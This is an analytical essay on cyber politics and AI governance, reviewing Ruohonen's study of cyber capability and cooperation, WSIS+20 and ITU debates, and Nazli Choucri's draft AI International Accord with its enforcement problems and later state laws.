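Ruohonen measured cooperation by the number and formality of a country's cyber security agreements and, separately, by its support for cyber norms, scored on eleven criteria that were mostly about participation in international organisations. The measure of military capability combined a country's published strategy, the number of its military cyber staff, and the age of its cyber command. The measure of cyber power combined publicly attributed attacks with the offensive intentions in official documents. Ruohonen classed five countries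 as small: Estonia, Lithuania, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. Ruohonen found these:

| | Agreements | Support for norms |
|---|---|---|
| Military cyber capability | −0.32 | −0.48 |
| Attacks and offensive intentions | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Being a small state | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Only the −0.48 was statistically significant. Countries with more military capability tended to support norms less, as the first hypothesis predicted. Ruohonen still rejected all three hypotheses, the first because the effect in a regression was extremely small.

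The first hypothesis was rejected too quickly. The size of a regression coefficient depends on the units used, and adding one person to a cyber force of thousands should not change a country's diplomacy much. The correlation of −0.48 does not depend on units. Squaring it gives 0.23, so differences in capability account for about 23 percent of the variation in support for norms, which is a fair amount for one variable.

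When Ruohonen used the index's own, broader capability score instead, the relationship turned positive. More capable countries had more agreements (p = 0.028) and supported norms more (p = 0.003). Military strength may be associated with less cooperation and general technical strength with more. Alternatively, the positive relationship may arise partly because the broader score and the measures of cooperation come from the same index.

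The sample is also small, at 29 countries. A correlation, positive or negative, has to be stronger than about 0.37 to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Ruohonen did not try to generalise from the sample or make causal claims. The study gives little support to the view that using cyber power makes a state uncooperative, but it leaves open whether building up cyber forces does.

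### Internet governance in 2025 and 2026

Governments chose to keep the private model in 2025, when the UN reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The review ended on 17 December 2025 with a text adopted by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), member states agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and stressed the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns.

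But the document also retains "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from the Tunis summit for giving governments a larger and more equal role in internet policy. It calls for dialogue among governments within the Internet Governance Forum, with other stakeholders taking part.

The consensus was fragile. Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain, recounts that objections to a late draft covered several dozen paragraphs and that a compromise version drew similar objections days before the deadline. The president of the General Assembly had to intervene. RCC, a communications organisation of post-Soviet states, says the text supports consolidating "a multilateral approach", among other aims. Multi-stakeholder advocates read it in nearly the opposite way. Digital Watch, which reports on digital diplomacy, noted the same tension between the multi-stakeholder model and state sovereignty when the text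 was adopted. The next high-level review is due in 2035.

The argument moved to the ITU well before then. Ahead of the ITU's conference in Doha, scheduled for 9 to 27 November 2026, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) said a central question was whether ITU resolutions would reflect the UN text or expand the ITU's authority over internet governance. EU governments had agreed in June to defend the multi-stakeholder model at the conference, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). Fourteen years after Choucri's book, the same institutions were still central to the dispute.

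States have a firmer hold on cyber security. A UN working group discussed it from 2021 to 2025, as Lopez Conte (2026) details in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*. UNIDIR (2026) describes the group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, as a forum for "State-led discussions". At its first substantive meeting, in July 2026, one dispute was about who else could attend. Some states had objected to accrediting outside organisations. Others complained that this shut out expertise, while defenders of the objections replied that the agreed rules allowed them and that they kept the talks from becoming politicised.

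Governments also disagree about what they need protection from. The EU and others stressed ransomware. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the meeting, emphasized the official view that the greatest danger is the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. A rule against interference could cover a foreign news site as well as a cyberattack, so the two sides could agree on its wording while wanting protection from different things.

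### The closest of the four futures

The present resembles the garrison state more than it does Choucri's other three futures. Governments filter content, build cyber forces and sponsor attacks on one another, and they have largely reserved the main UN forum on cybersecurity for themselves. Their cooperation on voluntary norms and procedures has not stopped the attacks and is too limited to count as a grand bargain. Cyber anarchy describes the ransomware trade well, but states have recovered more power than that scenario implies.

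The garrison is incomplete, though, because ICANN and the IETF still maintain a common technical system that looks more like the global cyber commons. Ronald Deibert and Louis Pauly, whom Banta discusses, explain this mixture well. They argue that states need an open network to spy on and influence other countries, and that the same openness keeps them from sealing their own borders. Milton Mueller likewise expects states to adapt the global internet to their own laws without breaking it up.

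Choucri's table would describe the internet better if analysts applied it to each layer separately. The rules for moving data would then fall under the commons, and much of the politics of information and security would fall under the garrison state. A transfer of ICANN's work to the ITU would be the clearest sign that sovereign control had reached the internet's technical core. The result would be a grand bargain if China, Russia and the United States could agree on how to use that control, and a larger garrison state if they could not.

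## What Choucri carried from the book into her work on AI governance

*International Relations in the Cyber Age* (2018), which Choucri wrote with Clark, is the main link between *Cyberpolitics* and her work on AI. The two had been studying the internet layer by layer since 2012. The book's two central ideas are the co-evolution dilemma, which she later applied explicitly to AI, and control point analysis, a way to identify who can control which part of a system.

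Both ideas date from the time of the first book. In a working paper of November 2012, Choucri and Clark wrote that cyberspace and international politics had begun to shape each other, but that scholars had few concepts for describing how online practice might conflict with the established norms of states. They called this the co-evolution dilemma. By 2018 their emphasis had moved to speed. According to the publisher's summary, they found that the internet was evolving "much faster than the tools for regulating it".

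A government that wants to regulate a new online service has to study it, then draft and pass a law. By then the service may have changed, and millions of people may depend on it. Political decisions in turn limit what the technology can become. For example, when the United States handed the internet's address system to a private body in 1998, it made a later transfer to the UN much harder.

Most new technologies develop faster than the law at first, so the gap is a real dilemma only if it lasts. The record is mixed. States took years to learn how to filter and monitor the web, but many did learn.

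### Finding out who can control what

Control point analysis starts with something a user wants to do, such as creating a web page or retrieving one. The analyst lists the steps this takes and asks at each step who could interfere, how, and with what result. Choucri explains the method in the final report on the research project behind the first book.

When someone opens a foreign news site, their device connects through an internet provider, looks up the site's address and fetches the page from a server. The provider could block the connection, whoever runs the lookup service could return a false address, and the hosting company could delete the page. If the reader starts from a search engine, the search company could leave the site out of its results. Researchers can check each of these possibilities, whereas "Who controls the internet?" is too vague to answer.

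Clark compared the United States, China and Google in this way. In *Control point analysis*, he observes that internet providers act for profit, while governments have aims that range from wider access to the survival of the regime. The method can analyze a state and a company together, which is difficult with lateral pressure theory. Its main limit is that it identifies who could block a page, but not who would win if a company refused a government's order to block it.

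The publisher presents Choucri and Clark's 2018 book as groundwork for a new theory of international relations. Lateral pressure appears in none of its twelve chapter titles, while control points appear in two and co-evolution in four. Titles are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the older theory had become less central.

### The draft accord on AI

The Artificial Intelligence International Accord (AIIA) came out of the Boston Global Forum, a think tank that Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, co-founded and chairs. In 2018, Dukakis called for an international accord on AI. In January 2021, the Forum announced an initiative to create one (*Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative*). Choucri drafted the framework, and the Forum scheduled her to present version 1.0 at a UN Centennial roundtable that April (*Professor Nazli Choucri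 will present the Framework for AI International Accord*, 2021).

The full draft is Choucri's chapter in *Remaking the World*, a 2021 collection that Nguyen Anh Tuan edited for the Forum. She warns of "the potential for the total loss of human control" and says no authoritative methods exist for reviewing and regulating algorithms. She was still hopeful about agreement, partly because at least 20 countries had announced AI strategies with common themes such as research, skills and data standards. By November 2023 she counted about 74 countries with AI policies, in remarks the Forum published as *Professor Nazli Choucri*. These numbers are weak evidence of common ground, though, because countries can publish strategies for competing with each other.

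Choucri wants the accord to include six groups: individuals, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators, and analysts of ethics and responsibility. Under her proposals, individuals would have rights over their data, a right to AI education and a right to a say in AI policy, along with a duty not to spread malware or misinformation. Governments would adopt international standards and reward responsible use. Companies would allow independent audits, and civil society organisations would monitor both companies and governments. The UN and other international bodies would create legal foundations and bring willing parties together to design international courts for AI. Choucri lists no separate measures for innovators or ethics analysts, although a code of ethics would cover developers.

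The accord has four principles:

1. Fairness and justice for all.
2. Responsibility and accountability for decisions, both private and public.
3. The precautionary principle for innovations and applications.
4. Ethics in AI, built from precepts that different cultures share.

Choucri announces "five basic principles" in both the printed chapter and *Framework for AI Global Accord*, the online selection from it, but she lists and explains only four. The Forum changed the number to four when it adapted the chapter for its *Shared Framework for Global Governance AI Assistants and ChatGPT* (2023). Most likely, Choucri miscounted or cut a principle from an earlier draft.

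The third principle comes from environmental policy, where it usually means that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is not a good reason to delay preventing it. Under that reading, a developer might have to withhold an AI system that nobody could show to be safe. Choucri's version is milder. She writes that the principle supports innovation, "does not push for regulation", and favours exploring the unknown with care. She also says that unrestricted use of AI is unacceptable and that a total ban may be unreasonable for now. Most possible policies lie between those positions, so a government deciding whether to allow a powerful new model would still need to know how much evidence of safety to demand.

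Choucri proposes a support system for the accord that includes a multidisciplinary scientific committee, which would review innovations independently and give directions for safe use. It also includes a code of ethics for developers and users, certification of AI assistants, and systems to monitor how governments, companies and individuals use AI. A World Alliance for Digital Governance would act as "the global authority to enforce the emergent accord".

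### Who would enforce the accord

The enforcing authority is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. Choucri places the accord in a tradition of social order that rests on agreement and "not the use of force nor formal regulation or legislation". In the preamble she leaves all implementation measures to national authorities. She expects companies to adopt common rules "with penalties for noncompliance" and to support systems of sanctions, but in her end note she writes that punishments "do not work". She reasons that many technology companies are larger than most countries, which leaves the question of "Whom to punish?"

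Part of the trouble probably comes from the Social Contract for the AI Age, an earlier statement of values and duties that the Forum put forward. Choucri co-wrote it, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence International Accord*. The Social Contract already included penalties for companies and an enforcer, the Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance. The AIIA has a very similar body called the World Alliance for Digital Governance.

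The new name suits an accord open to every country, but that openness makes enforcement harder. An alliance of democracies could agree on rules and refuse to trade with countries that break them, while a universal alliance has to enforce the rules against its own members, including the most powerful ones. The Forum returned to an alliance of "major world democracies" in its 2023 framework.

There are ways to make the design consistent. Choucri calls consensus "often a necessary precursor" for managing change, so she may mean that agreement comes first and enforcement later. Or the alliance could coordinate national regulators without having powers of its own. But the contradiction remains, because she doesn't choose between these options in the chapter or say who would run the alliance or what would happen if a national authority refused to act.

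Choucri seems to have regarded such questions as open, and the AIIA is best read as an agenda for negotiations. In remarks from December 2021, published as *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action* (2022), she suggested aiming for an international team to negotiate an accord or treaty and settling the key issues before lawyers began detailed drafting. When she reissued the framework as an MIT working paper, *Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), she still called it "an initial response".

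Others doubt that AI needs a central authority. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that AI changes too quickly and raises too many issues for one body to handle. They prefer overlapping networks of governments, companies, standards bodies and experts, so that if one forum stalls, another can carry on. They model this on the internet, which has no central governing body.

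Choucri's own diagnosis gives them some support, because if national governments are too slow for AI, a worldwide body that needs consensus will probably be slower. But networks are weak too, because developers can ignore voluntary codes. Kerry and colleagues also concede that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet after the fact. Choucri saw that someone needs the power to enforce rules on AI, but national regulators seem better suited to this than a World Alliance.

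### Companies, pace and the case against a pause

Three years later, Choucri (2024) returned to the power of companies in *Power and governance in the age of AI*, a commentary for the think tank New America. The commentary begins with the co-evolution dilemma. States have responded to digital change with new rules and new uses of old law, but she thinks this has not been enough. Neither cyberspace nor the international system has a central authority, so large technology companies do things that states cannot, and this gives the companies a kind of legitimacy. They can then set rules for everyone in pursuit of their private interests, without being accountable to the people affected.

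In Choucri's earlier work, the clearest cases of private authority were organisations such as ICANN. Technology companies are a harder case because their boards answer mainly to shareholders. Kerry and colleagues note that ICANN's board has been accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet" since the US government gave up its role.

Choucri thinks AI will make the problem much worse. She compares it to household appliances because it is spreading everywhere, and warns that open models, which anyone can download and modify, give lone inventors almost unrestricted freedom to "innovate". She also worries about big companies, although a company has less control over AI if anyone can modify it at home. Both worries can be justified, but at different stages. Kerry and colleagues report that through 2024 only a few countries and large companies could afford to develop the most advanced models,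 but many more people can adapt a model after its release.

Control point analysis would have helped here. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account. Once it lets people download the model, it loses both control points, and a rule that relies on the company to stop misuse will no longer work. Choucri doesn't use the method in the commentary or in the AIIA chapter, although it is probably the 2018 book's most useful tool for deciding whom a rule on AI should cover.

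Choucri calls existing efforts "far from adequate", including calls for a pause in AI development and regulation of particular applications. At a minimum, she wants powerful companies to publish protocols for accountability and transparency in all their future AI development and deployment, so that the public can review them.

She gives no argument against a pause, and her diagnosis could support one. If institutions fail because technology moves too fast, slowing the technology would help. The other obvious remedy is to speed up the rules, but in the AIIA chapter she had rejected rules that change as fast as technology because they "would create chaos". The best case for her protocols is that some rules, such as a duty to disclose risks and answer for decisions, can stay the same while the technology changes.

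However, a company that writes its own protocol gains more of the rule-making power that worries Choucri, unless someone can make it change the text. She asks for public review but doesn't propose a reviewer who could require changes. The AIIA's independent audits would be a useful addition.

### What lasted from 2012

Choucri doesn't cite the 2012 book in the AIIA chapter or the 2024 commentary, so most of the links in this table are inferences from similar claims. The co-evolution dilemma is the exception, since she names it in 2024.

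| Idea | In the work of 2012 | In the AI work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private authority | Private organisations run most of the internet | Technology companies fill gaps that states leave | Persists |
| Many kinds of actor | Individuals, companies and other groups matter alongside states | Six groups, none of which the accord can leave out | Persists |
| Demand for global norms | A growing push for them | A draft accord | Persists, now as a proposal |
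| Gap in pace | Near-instant action and constant change as features of cyberspace | The main reason why institutions fall behind | Much more prominent |
| Precautionary principle | Not a main theme | One of four principles | Added |
| Loss of human control | Not a main theme | A reason for the accord | Added |
| Master variables (population, resources, technology) | The basis of lateral pressure theory | Not used in the chapter or the commentary | Recedes |
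| State profiles | The way to sort countries | Not used in the chapter or the commentary | Recedes |

Choucri has also kept her three domains, which she described in the 2023 remarks as interconnected worlds that few people could bring together.

Choucri's proposal for an accord leaves out lateral pressure theory. The omission is understandable, since a proposal has a different purpose from a theory of why states expand, but it leaves a gap. The theory implies that countries with advanced technology and growing needs will look abroad for the chips, energy and minerals that AI requires, and will come into conflict with others doing the same. An accord has to give these rivals a reason to accept limits. In 2021 Choucri relied on acting early, writing that the lines of political contention were "not yet clearly drawn".

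By November 2025 Choucri was calling AI geopolitics "one of the greatest dilemmas", according to *Governance, Security, and Alignment* (2025), the Boston Global Forum's summary of a talk she gave at Harvard. She did not develop the point there. Kerry and colleagues give a reason for concern, describing cooperation between the United States and China on AI as tentative and narrow. If it stayed that way, a worldwide agreement would be very hard to reach.

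The same talk shows how much Choucri's view of the dangers had changed since 2012. She said people understood much better how AI could improve cybersecurity than how cyberattacks could compromise AI. She also said she was surprised by MIT research on digital harms, which found that human malice was not the main cause and that automated processes increasingly produced harm on a large scale. In the first book, the difficulty was often identifying an attacker, whereas investigators may know which company built an automated system and still not know why it caused harm. Choucri described the central problem as alignment, or getting AI systems to do what humans intend, and thought ethics alone would not solve it.

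### What governments have done since

Governments have since adopted or proposed several measures that resemble Choucri's, although there is no evidence that she influenced them, and ideas such as audits had many other advocates. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027 for those with annual revenue above $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These frameworks are close to the protocols she asked for in 2024, except that New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue, so her doubts about punishment may apply. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), making a legal requirement of something the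 AIIA expected of companies. Choucri had also hoped that the UN's Summit of the Future would produce a decision to work towards an accord. The summit's 2024 Global Digital Compact instead started a scientific panel on AI, which resembles her scientific committee but has no accord to support. The closest measure to the AIIA is the Manchester Compact, a proposed agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain plans to seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), but would first have to persuade the other members, including the United States and China.
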